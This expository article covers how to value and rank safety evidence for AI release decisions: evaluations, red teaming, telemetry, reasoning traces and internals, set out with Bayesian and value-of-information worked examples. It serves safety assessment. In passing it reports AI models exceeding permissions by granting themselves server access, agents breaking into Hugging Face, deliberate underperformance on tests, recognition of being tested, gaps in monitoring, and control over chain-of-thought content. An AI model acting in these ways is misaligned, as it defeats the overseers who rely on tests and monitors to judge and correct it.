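# Which information sources most improve the safety assessment of AI systems, and how to rank them by marginal value

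## Safety data sources and the judgements they inform

A safety assessment of an AI system is a judgement about how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Developers make one before they decide to release a model, and regulators, large customers and outside testers increasingly make their own. They work from safety data: test results, reports from people who tried to make the model misbehave, usage records, incident reports, the model's written reasoning, its internal computations and the developer's private documents. Few assessors see all of it. Companies restrict access to some of the data, some does not exist until people use the system, and all of it takes time to read, so assessors have to choose what to ask for.

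The value of a source depends on the decision it informs, as an invented case shows. A developer's staff have used a new model for a month, and two assessors advise on public release. Assessor A has only the test report, in which the model never went beyond its permissions in 400 trial tasks. Assessor B has only the log of the month's use, in which the model three times gave itself access to servers that nobody had cleared it to use. A recommends release and B recommends delay. Giving A the log would probably have improved the advice more than giving B the test report. But if the decision depended on whether the model could help a novice culture a pathogen, B would learn almost nothing from a month of office work, and the test report would be more useful.

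### What each source contains

There is no standard list of sources. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs to a risk estimate into experimental data, historical data and expert judgement, while *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts safety evidence into seven categories. Assessors usually have to negotiate for data, so grouping sources by who holds the data is more practical for them.

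Evaluations are tests in which researchers give a model questions or tasks and score what it does. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and behaviour evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as deceiving its user. The developer runs most of them, during training and again before release. Outside evaluators tend to get access late and have little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but got four, although under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Realistic tests take even more resources, since many require qualified human participants or a lot of computing power, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,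 Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out.

Evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one, because a failure may only reflect poor testing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error) in one benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how the model behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

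Red-teamers look for prompts or sequences of steps that make a model do harm or bypass its safeguards, and they report what worked. Developers usually hold the full report and publish extracts. Most red teaming happens shortly before release, though a team can also attack a live system, and the main cost is skilled labour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking just part of the monitoring that Anthropic runs on its internal agents. A red-team report is good evidence that a vulnerability exists but poor evidence of how often people will encounter it, because the attackers chose attempts that they thought would succeed. In arguing against interpreting attack success rates too simply, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Anthropic's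 description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede quantitative tests.

Telemetry is the data that a system records automatically while it runs: conversations, tool calls (the model's instructions to other programs) and monitor alerts. The companies that operate the model, or build products on it, hold this data. The earliest telemetry comes from the developer's own staff, before the public has the model, but most arrives after the release decision, too late to inform it. Analysis is the main expense, and Charnock and colleagues note that running the best monitors over all traffic costs so much that developers often reserve them for the riskiest activity. Privacy restricts sharing, and Ziosi and colleagues find that even the developers who publish usage statistics release only anonymised, high-level figures. Telemetry also doesn't show what people do with an answer,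 and its record of the system's activity may be incomplete. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

Incident logs record harms and near misses. Companies keep private ones, and anybody can read public collections such as the AI Incident Database. The logs take little effort to read, but they contain data only because something went wrong. Public reporting is largely voluntary, so the number of entries depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the number of failures. The experts whom Jackson and colleagues consulted also complained that an entry often establishes that an incident happened without specifying which of the AI system's capabilities contributed to it. In cybersecurity, the common vulnerability trackers typically leave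 out AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Traces are available whenever such a model runs, in training, testing or use, but reading millions of them requires a second model, which itself needs checking. Developers hold the raw text and rarely let outsiders see it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that traces can help an evaluator distinguish a refusal, or an apparent weakness, from a true limit of skill. Traces omit any reasoning the model does not write down, and this omission is becoming more serious. Charnock and colleagues, citing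 OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, report that Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what its chain of thought contains.

Model internals are the numbers inside the network: its weights and the activations it computes to produce each output. *Expanding External Access* defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to words, and white-box access as full access to the internal computations. Developers of closed models have white-box access from the first training run. They also hold the training data, which may reveal what the model learned to imitate. Outsiders mostly had black-box access as of December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

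Companies resist giving access to their models' internals because they fear losing trade secrets and exposing personal data, and the benefit of that access depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one received. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped a model's answers. It mattered less than extra queries and computing power for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditor's training.

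Company information includes facts about the developer such as how much agent activity its monitors cover, who reviews the alerts, and what permissions internal agents have. Employees have this information at every stage of development, but sharing it with an outsider takes vetting, confidentiality agreements and a good deal of staff time. A single missing detail can matter a lot. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. An assessor who knew the percentage but not this exception would have underestimated the risk. Companies also can't share what they haven't measured. Anthropic, for instance, acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. Companies can also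 withhold what they do know. METR let each participant redact non-public information or leave the exercise without any announcement.

### Four judgements that an assessor may have to make

"Is it safe?" can stand for quite different judgements, and a source that improves one of them may do nothing for another.

Judgements about the rate of a common fault, such as how often a model invents a legal citation, are the easiest to check. Evaluations give an early estimate based on test prompts, but it may not hold for the questions that lawyers ask. Telemetry supplies those questions, so reviewers can count the errors in the model's answers.

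A hidden tendency is a disposition that shows only in conditions the tester has not created. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous skills has a hidden tendency. Some evaluators set honeypots, which are situations where a model could misbehave apparently unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart argue that honeypots can expose a misaligned model but can never give robust evidence that a model is aligned, since a sophisticated model may recognise the trap. Reasoning traces and model internals look most promising for judging hidden tendencies, because they offer evidence beyond the behaviour the model displays.

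A safety test can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100, a test of 1,000 independent conversations will almost certainly reveal it, since the probability of a clean result is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the fault occurs once in a million conversations, the same test comes out clean 99.9% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Kaur (2026) derives the harm rate that separates these two cases in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Above that rate, a benchmark of modest size can certify safety to a stated standard, and a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below it, no passive benchmark of feasible size can certify safety, given roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. An assessor then has to judge safety by other means,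 for example from the steps that an attacker would need to complete.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate requires assessing the organisation as well as the model. A model with dangerous skills may pose little risk behind good controls, and a company with a well-behaved model may also run an internal tool with far wider permissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one component as a finding about the whole. For example, an audit of the flagship product may miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, or staff may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that the result describes a configuration nobody uses any more. More testing of the same model would not correct either mistake, but company information might.

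### Measuring what a source adds

A source's stand-alone value is how much it improves the assessment when the assessor has nothing else, and its marginal value is how much it adds to the sources the assessor already has. If v(S) is the average quality of assessments made with a set of sources S, the stand-alone value of source x is v({x}) − v(∅), where ∅ means no sources, and its marginal value is v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S). The two may differ widely. For example, a company's incident log could be very informative by itself but add almost nothing for someone who has already read the telemetry from which the staff compiled it.

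Measuring the quality of an assessment requires ground truth, the fact against which the assessment is scored. Researchers can create ground truth by building systems whose properties they know. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with differing gaps in their treatment of two groups, so they could compare every estimate with the actual gap. Researchers can also compare a prediction made before release with the rate that telemetry later shows. Both methods are of limited use for catastrophes because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, the events have not happened and near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented.

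When the true outcome is known, a scoring rule grades a stated probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, in the version where lower is better, is −ln of the probability the assessor gave to what happened. Under both rules, assessors get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, if an event has probability q, the expected Brier score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

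The two assessors estimate the probability that the released model will exceed its permissions within a month. A puts it at 10% from the test report, and B puts it at 70% from the log. After exchanging documents, both settle on 60%. When the event happens, A's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.16 and A's logarithmic score from 2.30 to 0.51. B's Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.09 to 0.16, but one outcome is not enough to show that the test report is useless. Had the event not happened, the exchange would have improved B's score and worsened A's. Over many such cases, if events given a 60% probability happen 60% of the time, the formula gives an average Brier gain of (0.1 − 0.6)² = 0.25 for adding the log to A's file and (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 for adding the test report to B's. For this judgement, adding the log was therefore much more useful than adding the test report.

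The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. Suppose one assessor gives a disaster a probability of 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and the disaster occurs. Their Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, are almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A study that used the Brier score alone could therefore miss most of what a source contributed to a judgement about catastrophe. Neither score measures how much the improvement is worth to the person deciding, which requires a separate quantity, the value of information.

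### An open problem in the 2026 literature

Researchers can use scores of this kind to identify which source helped, but only afterwards and on cases with known answers. An assessor facing a live decision needs a method for choosing and combining sources beforehand, and the field has not agreed on one. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, conclude that principled ways of selecting and aggregating experimental, historical and expert data "remain an open problem". This is partly because researchers design most evaluations to be reproducible and comparable across models, under simplified conditions, whereas risk modellers need figures for adaptive attackers and varied settings. Experts supply estimates where those figures are missing, but they struggle to give informed ones without test results or incidents to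 calibrate on.

Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar position by starting from the standards used in older industries. One of their open problems is how risk analysts can combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies (experiments on how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm). They class this as a challenge to established risk management rather than a problem of implementation, which suggests that borrowing a procedure from aviation or nuclear power will not be enough.

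One candidate method is a Bayesian network, which represents the causes of a harm as linked variables and revises their probabilities as benchmark results, red-team findings or incidents come in. The links are hard to specify because their number grows quickly, from ten pairwise relations among five parameters to 45 among ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the parameters are independent. They consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The same difficulty arises when the sources themselves are correlated, meaning that their errors tend to occur together.

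## How much one source can tell, and what that is worth

Before combining sources, an assessor needs to know how far a single result should change their mind. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the system is hazardous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Bayes' rule turns the assessor's old odds of hazard into new ones by a single multiplication:

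odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability that a system is hazardous corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Suppose an evaluation raises an alarm for 80% of hazardous systems and 20% of acceptable ones. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 2.7%. If hazardous and acceptable systems produce some result equally often, its ratio is 1 and it should not change the odds, even if it looks worrying.

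Statisticians often measure the strength of a result in bits, using the absolute value of the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit doubles or halves the odds. The alarm and the silence above each change the odds by a factor of four, so each carries two bits. Bits from independent trials add up.

A likelihood ratio compares two definite hypotheses. "Hazardous" has to mean something like "produces harmful output in 1% of trials", and "acceptable" needs a number too. If either is vague, an assessor can't work out how strong the evidence in a test report is.

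### What a clean test proves

Let p1 be the harm rate of a hazardous system and p0 that of an acceptable one. As with the rare faults discussed earlier, the hazardous system gets through n independent trials without harm with probability (1 − p1)^n. Dividing by the same expression for the acceptable system gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

For small rates this is close to e^(−n(p1 − p0)). Here n(p1 − p0) is the number of extra failures the tester would expect from the hazardous system, and a clean test is strong evidence only if that number is well above zero.

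Kaur applies the formula to a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur assumes that the acceptable system has half the harm rate of the hazardous one, because 50% is the most common reduction claimed in safety reports. The table gives Kaur's figures in bits and, in brackets, how each result would change an initial 10% probability of hazard.

| Harm rate of the hazardous system | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
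|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards acceptable (0.8%) | 2.77 bits towards acceptable (1.6%) |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards acceptable (2.9%) | 0.88 bits towards acceptable (5.7%) |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits towards acceptable (7.9%) | 0.625 bits towards hazardous (14.6%) |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits towards acceptable (9.8%) | 0.963 bits towards hazardous (17.8%) |

So the same clean results are nearly conclusive at a harm rate of 1% but provide little information at 0.1%. They would provide about twice as many bits if "acceptable" meant never doing the harm, though still only 0.75 bits at the 0.1% rate.

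By Kaur's threshold, a clean result on 520 prompts outweighs a single failure when the harm rate is above about 0.13%. This is easy to misread, because above about 0.27% a single failure is itself reassuring. At a rate of 1%, for example, a hazardous system should fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure suggests the system is acceptable. Only between about 0.13% and 0.27% does a single failure count against the system but carry less weight than a clean result.

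A failure is also evidence about whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. If a tester reproduces the output by a procedure that would wrongly report success 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio for "can" against "cannot" is about 100, or 6.6 bits. When the harm is rare, a clean result has a ratio close to 1, whatever the size of the test. Kaur warns against comparing this calculation with the one about rates, since they are for different questions. An assessor worried about frequent rudeness needs the rate calculation, while one worried about a recipe for a nerve agent may need only the capability calculation.

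Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a given testing budget. There is one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of hazard. The strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can give is a clean result on every prompt, so the formula above gives the safety ceiling directly, and rescoring or reformatting the same raw results cannot raise it. A laboratory can therefore calculate, before running a test, the most that the test could show. Cutting the odds of hazard tenfold takes 458 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and about 460,000 at 0.001%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000.

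Even when a clean result is only weak evidence of safety, it sets an upper limit on the harm rate. If 520 trials produce no harm, the rate is below 0.57%, about one in 174, with 95% confidence. Kaur thinks laboratories should report such limits, which they can calculate from data they already have.

The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, and it assumes its harm rates rather than measuring them. But the algebra is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce the table. Readers have to take on trust that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

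Independence often fails because benchmark authors write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the 3.78 bits in the table shrink to about 1.1. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation. The prompts would be even less independent if a model followed a single policy whenever it detected a test.

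Reports don't always make clear what counts as a trial. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic wrote that four of 328 held-out prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not state how many were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which users would experience.

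A test that does not resemble real use is harder to fix. Without further assumptions, a clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

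### Why a red team's success rate is the wrong measure

Red-team reports usually give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful output. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the red team succeeds against a hazardous model (q1) and the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one (q0). A successful campaign has a likelihood ratio of q1/q0, and an unsuccessful one has (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

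Two hypothetical red teams each break 90% of hazardous models, but one breaks 10% of acceptable models and the other breaks 85%. When the more selective team succeeds, the odds that the model is hazardous rise ninefold, and when it fails they fall ninefold, which is 3.17 bits of evidence either way. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence of safety as that failure. When the less selective team succeeds, the odds rise by only 6%, because it would probably have succeeded against an acceptable model too. When it fails, they fall by a third. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real red team, but they show that teams with the same success rate against hazardous models can provide very different amounts of evidence.

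Each trial here is a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning.

To estimate q1, the red team needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability or behaviour. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable, and establishing that is the problem the red team is meant to help solve. If testers can only put an upper limit on q0, they can still calculate a minimum weight for a failed attack.

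An unselective red team, one that can break every model, can still be useful. Its results help little in deciding whether this model is unusually dangerous, but the developer may learn from its report exactly which safeguard to repair.

### What a source is worth in a release decision

Likelihood ratios measure how much a result should change an assessor's beliefs, but the value of that change depends on what the assessor can do about it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966 by asking what a building contractor should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. Health economists now routinely use it to decide whether another clinical trial is worth funding. *Value of Information Analysis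 for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of sample information, which a particular study of a given size would provide.

A simple release decision illustrates the calculation. A developer believes there is a 10% chance that a new model is hazardous. Releasing a hazardous model causes a loss of 100 units, releasing an acceptable one causes no loss, and delaying causes a loss of 12 in either case. With no further information, releasing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is less than 12, so the developer releases. With a perfect source, the developer would delay only if the model were hazardous. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so perfect information is worth 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 units.

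The evaluation that detects 80% of hazardous models and gives false alarms for 20% of acceptable ones raises an alarm in 26% of cases, 8% correctly and 18% falsely. After an alarm, the probability of hazard is 31%. The developer should then delay, because release has an expected loss of 30.8 and delay a loss of 12. If there is no alarm, the developer should release, even though the evaluation misses a hazardous model in 2% of all cases. The overall expected loss is 0.26 × 12 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.12, so the evaluation is worth 4.88.

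Telemetry from a small pilot flags only 60% of hazardous models, because some faults don't show up in a month of use, but it wrongly flags only 5% of acceptable ones. The expected cost with telemetry is 0.105 × 12 + 0.04 × 100 = 5.26, and the value of telemetry is 4.74, slightly less than that of the evaluation.

If the cost of delay rises to 40, the order changes. After an alarm from the evaluation, the expected cost of release is still 30.8, which is now less than the cost of delay. The developer would release whatever the evaluation showed, so the evaluation is worth nothing. An alarm from the telemetry raises the probability of hazard to 57%, which is enough to justify delay even at a cost of 40. The telemetry reduces the expected cost from 10 to 0.105 × 40 + 0.04 × 100 = 8.2, so it is worth 1.8.

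| Cost of delay | Value of perfect information | Value of the evaluation | Value of the telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 12 | 8.8 | 4.88 | 4.74 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a delay cost of 4, the telemetry has no value. The developer would delay without further information, and would still delay if the telemetry raised no alarm, because the remaining 4.5% probability of hazard is slightly too high to justify release. The two sources are equally valuable at a delay cost of about 12.9, so a small increase in the delay cost would erase the evaluation's lead at 12. The developer mainly needs to avoid missing a hazard when the delay cost is low, and to avoid false alarms when it is high.

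At a delay cost of 12, the developer should prefer the evaluation, even though a ranking by accuracy would put the telemetry first under both of the scoring rules described earlier. With a 10% prior, the telemetry reduces the expected Brier score by 0.026 and the evaluation by 0.015. The telemetry also provides more information on average, 0.13 bits against 0.10.

Accuracy is a reasonable measure when no single decision depends on the estimate, for example when a regulator publishes it for many readers. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for people who model the health effects of policies, treats the choice of which estimate to report as the decision and measures a study's benefit by how much it reduces the variance.

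The zeros in the table illustrate a general rule that information has no value for a decision it cannot change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this rule for companies that evaluate AI agents already in use. If the company cannot repair the agent, or set its repair schedule in advance, the gross value of evaluating is zero and the company loses what it spent on the evaluation. Similarly, Fenwick and colleagues point out that the most uncertain input to a model is not necessarily the one to study, since resolving the uncertainty may leave the best choice unchanged. For this reason, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to establish which decisions depend on a test before building it.

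Real assessors rarely have numbers as definite as 12 and 100. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, the cost of delay differs by laboratory and release and can't be observed directly, so the model uses a range of values. An assessor can do the same with the table above and see where the ranking changes. If the evaluation came first at every plausible cost of delay, the assessor could rank it first without knowing the exact figure.

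The probabilities need similar care. Fenwick and colleagues warn that analysts sometimes leave an input out of the uncertainty analysis because they have almost no data on it, which in effect assumes they know it exactly. An AI assessor makes this mistake by treating an evaluation's 80% detection rate as fixed when nobody knows how often the model recognises that it is being tested. It is better to give the detection rate a wide distribution, using expert judgement if necessary.

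### When one source beats another for every decision

The ranking of the evaluation and the telemetry reversed when the consequences of delay changed. Such a reversal cannot happen if one source is a degraded copy, or "garbling", of the other. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one source is at least as valuable as another for every possible decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) formally defines source Y as a garbling of source X if some random procedure, using only X's result, produces outputs with the same probabilities as Y's in every possible state of the world.

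Half of the theorem is easy to see. Anyone who has X can use the procedure to imitate Y and then do whatever they would have done with Y, so X can't be worth less than Y. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if no such procedure exists, Y is worth more than X for at least one decision.

Suppose the company running the pilot forwards only two out of every three alarms, chosen at random. The outside assessor sees alarms for 40% of hazardous models and 3.3% of acceptable ones. At a delay cost of 12, the forwarded alarms are worth 3.16, compared with 4.74 for the full telemetry. At a delay cost of 40, they are worth 1.2, compared with 1.8. No choice of costs or prior would make the forwarded alarms more valuable than the full telemetry. Kaur's observation that rescoring cannot raise the evidential ceiling relies on the same principle.

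Neither the evaluation nor the telemetry is a garbling of the other. Imitating the evaluation from the telemetry would mean turning telemetry alarms into evaluation alarms with a probability of 1.24, which is impossible. The reverse would need a negative probability. The table already implied this, since *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if two decision makers strictly prefer different sources, neither source can be a garbling of the other.

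*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) notes that a simple graph can represent any source when there are only two possible states, such as hazardous and acceptable. A version familiar from medical testing plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. One source dominates another if its line is never below the other's. Here the lines for the telemetry and the evaluation cross at a false-alarm rate of about 16%. The telemetry is better for assessors who can only tolerate a lower rate than that, and the evaluation is better for those who can tolerate a higher one.

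Some of the sources described earlier are related in this way. A public summary that a developer writes using only the full red-team report is a garbling of that report, and an incident log that staff compile entirely from telemetry is a garbling of that telemetry. White-box access includes everything black-box access provides, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, treats it as a basic requirement that observing two things together is at least as informative as observing one. In these cases, an assessor who can make full use of the data should prefer the richer source for any decision, leaving aside cost.

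But this relation is rare between sources of different kinds. Most choices assessors face, such as whether to ask for more evaluation time or a month of logs, have no answer that holds for every decision. Sources can still be ranked for one decision or a group of similar decisions, but the theorem means that a general claim such as "telemetry is more informative than evaluations" needs a stated purpose, unless someone can show that evaluation results are degraded copies of telemetry.

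### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Some of the values in the release example were zero, but none were negative, and this too is a general result. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published in 1990, long after his death. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967.

The argument is short. A developer who looks at a result before deciding can choose the best action for each possible result. A developer who doesn't look has to choose one action to cover them all. The first developer could always copy the second by ignoring the result, so looking can't lower the expected payoff. If r stands for a result, a for an action, and U(a | r) for the expected payoff of action a after result r, then

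Σ P(r) × max U(a | r) ≥ max Σ P(r) × U(a | r)

where each maximum is over the available actions. The two sides are equal if the same action is best after every result, which is why the evaluation was worth exactly zero at a delay cost of 40. The guarantee concerns expected payoffs. A particular result can still mislead, as the test report misled assessor B in the earlier example of the two assessors.

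According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, Good's proof assumes that the reasoner chooses the action with the highest expected payoff and updates by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that looking takes no money or time, forgoes no opportunities, and doesn't affect any event on which the action's success depends. An audit might easily break the last assumption, for example if staff stopped recording minor incidents once they knew that outsiders would read the log.

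Ahmed and Salow also argue that the result can fail when people observe something imprecisely. In their example, a clock has 60 unmarked positions, and someone who glances at it can locate the hand only to within one position either side. If the hand is at 53, the observer is left with 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the observer favours "even" when the truth is "odd", and the reverse happens at every even position. Someone who bets on odd or even after looking will therefore always bet wrong, and would do better not to look. The example depends on a disputed account of what the observer learns from a glance, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the matter is not obvious.

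Other philosophers have tested the assumption that the reasoner holds exact probabilities and learns things for certain. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to people who are unsure what they have observed but revise their probabilities by a suitable rule. That is encouraging for assessors, who seldom learn anything for certain. But Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, conclude that under decision theories they consider plausible, people with imprecise beliefs may have reason to avoid free evidence. This could apply to an assessor who will say only that the probability of hazard is between 1% and 30%.

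In practice, a more serious problem may be that one source reduces the effort people put into others. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI system and then chooses how much effort to spend gathering more information. Moderately informative advice can make the final decision worse, because it makes the person confident enough to stop looking even though it is not accurate enough to replace what they would have found. The saved effort may make this worthwhile for the person, but in a safety assessment the assessor saves the effort and the public bears the harm. An evaluation that found no problems could have this effect if it led an overworked assessor to skip the incident log. Real auditors also don't process all information as Bayes' rule requires, and some experiments have found that extra tools made them less accurate.

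### Subtracting the cost of collection and waiting

In practice, unlike in the theorem, information costs money and takes time to get. Fenwick and colleagues subtract the full cost of a study from the value of its information and call the difference the expected net benefit of sampling. They recommend calculating it for several designs and choosing the one with the highest result, or doing no further study if none is above zero. The value of perfect information is a useful early check because no study can be worth more than that. In the release example with a delay cost of 12, an assessor should reject any source that costs more than 8.8 without estimating its accuracy.

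Suppose the 12 units are the cost of a six-month delay, so each month of waiting costs 2. Suppose also that the evaluation and the pilot each take a month, in addition to any later delay, and that running the evaluation costs 1 unit and analysing the telemetry costs 0.5. The evaluation's net value is then 4.88 − 2 − 1 = 1.88, and the telemetry's is higher, at 4.74 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.24. If the developer's staff have already been using the model for a month, the telemetry requires no waiting and its net value rises to 4.24. If the six-month delay costs 40 units instead of 12, a month of waiting costs 6.7, which is more than perfect information would be worth, so a new pilot isn't worthwhile. Analysing existing telemetry would still have a net value of 1.3.

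These figures cover one decision, but information often serves several. Fenwick and colleagues give an example in which perfect information about three treatments is worth two years of life in full health per patient. Valuing each of those years at $50,000, the information is worth about $47 million if 100 patients are treated annually for five years. Similarly, AI evaluators can reuse a test suite on the next model, and telemetry can also help the developer adjust its monitors. An assessor who charges the whole cost to a single release will undervalue such sources. An assessor who overestimates how long the information will stay useful will overvalue them, and Fenwick and colleagues find that published studies give no clear justification for the periods they use.

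Instead of waiting or releasing a system fully, a developer can also release it to selected customers, which generates telemetry while exposing fewer people to a possible hazard. Health authorities sometimes do something similar by paying for a new treatment only for patients enrolled in a study, which is especially useful when reversing a general approval would be difficult or expensive. The case for a limited release is likewise strongest when the developer could not undo a full one, as when it publishes a model's weights.

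The information also loses value with age, because the model, its software and its users change. Zhang and Esposito represent this as a variance that grows by a fixed amount q each week. If each evaluation is fairly precise, the best interval between evaluations is roughly the square root of 2c/(κq), where c is the cost of an evaluation and κ is the weekly loss caused by each unit of variance. A system that drifts four times as fast therefore needs evaluations twice as often.

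Researchers estimated the drift for Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. After about five weeks, the uncertainty in a forecast of the agent's reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen at any software update. That estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden jumps in one agent's quality, so other systems may drift much faster or more slowly. The ratings added further error, because two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's whole improvement of 0.53 over the period. A company that read the raw scores would have missed most of that improvement when the stricter reviewer joined.

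## Ranking several sources that overlap or depend on each other

Suppose the developer in the release example can have both the evaluation and the telemetry, at a delay cost of 12, and that the two sources' errors are independent given the model's true state. A hazardous model that the evaluation misses is then no more likely than other hazardous models to escape the telemetry. Both sources flag a hazardous model with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Since 10% of models are hazardous, this happens in 4.8% of all cases. The other entries are calculated the same way.

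| Evaluation | Telemetry | Hazardous (share of all cases) | Acceptable (share of all cases) | Probability of hazard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 4.8% | 0.9% | 84% | Delay |
| Alarm | No alarm | 3.2% | 17.1% | 16% | Delay |
| No alarm | Alarm | 1.2% | 3.6% | 25% | Delay |
| No alarm | No alarm | 0.8% | 68.4% | 1.2% | Release |

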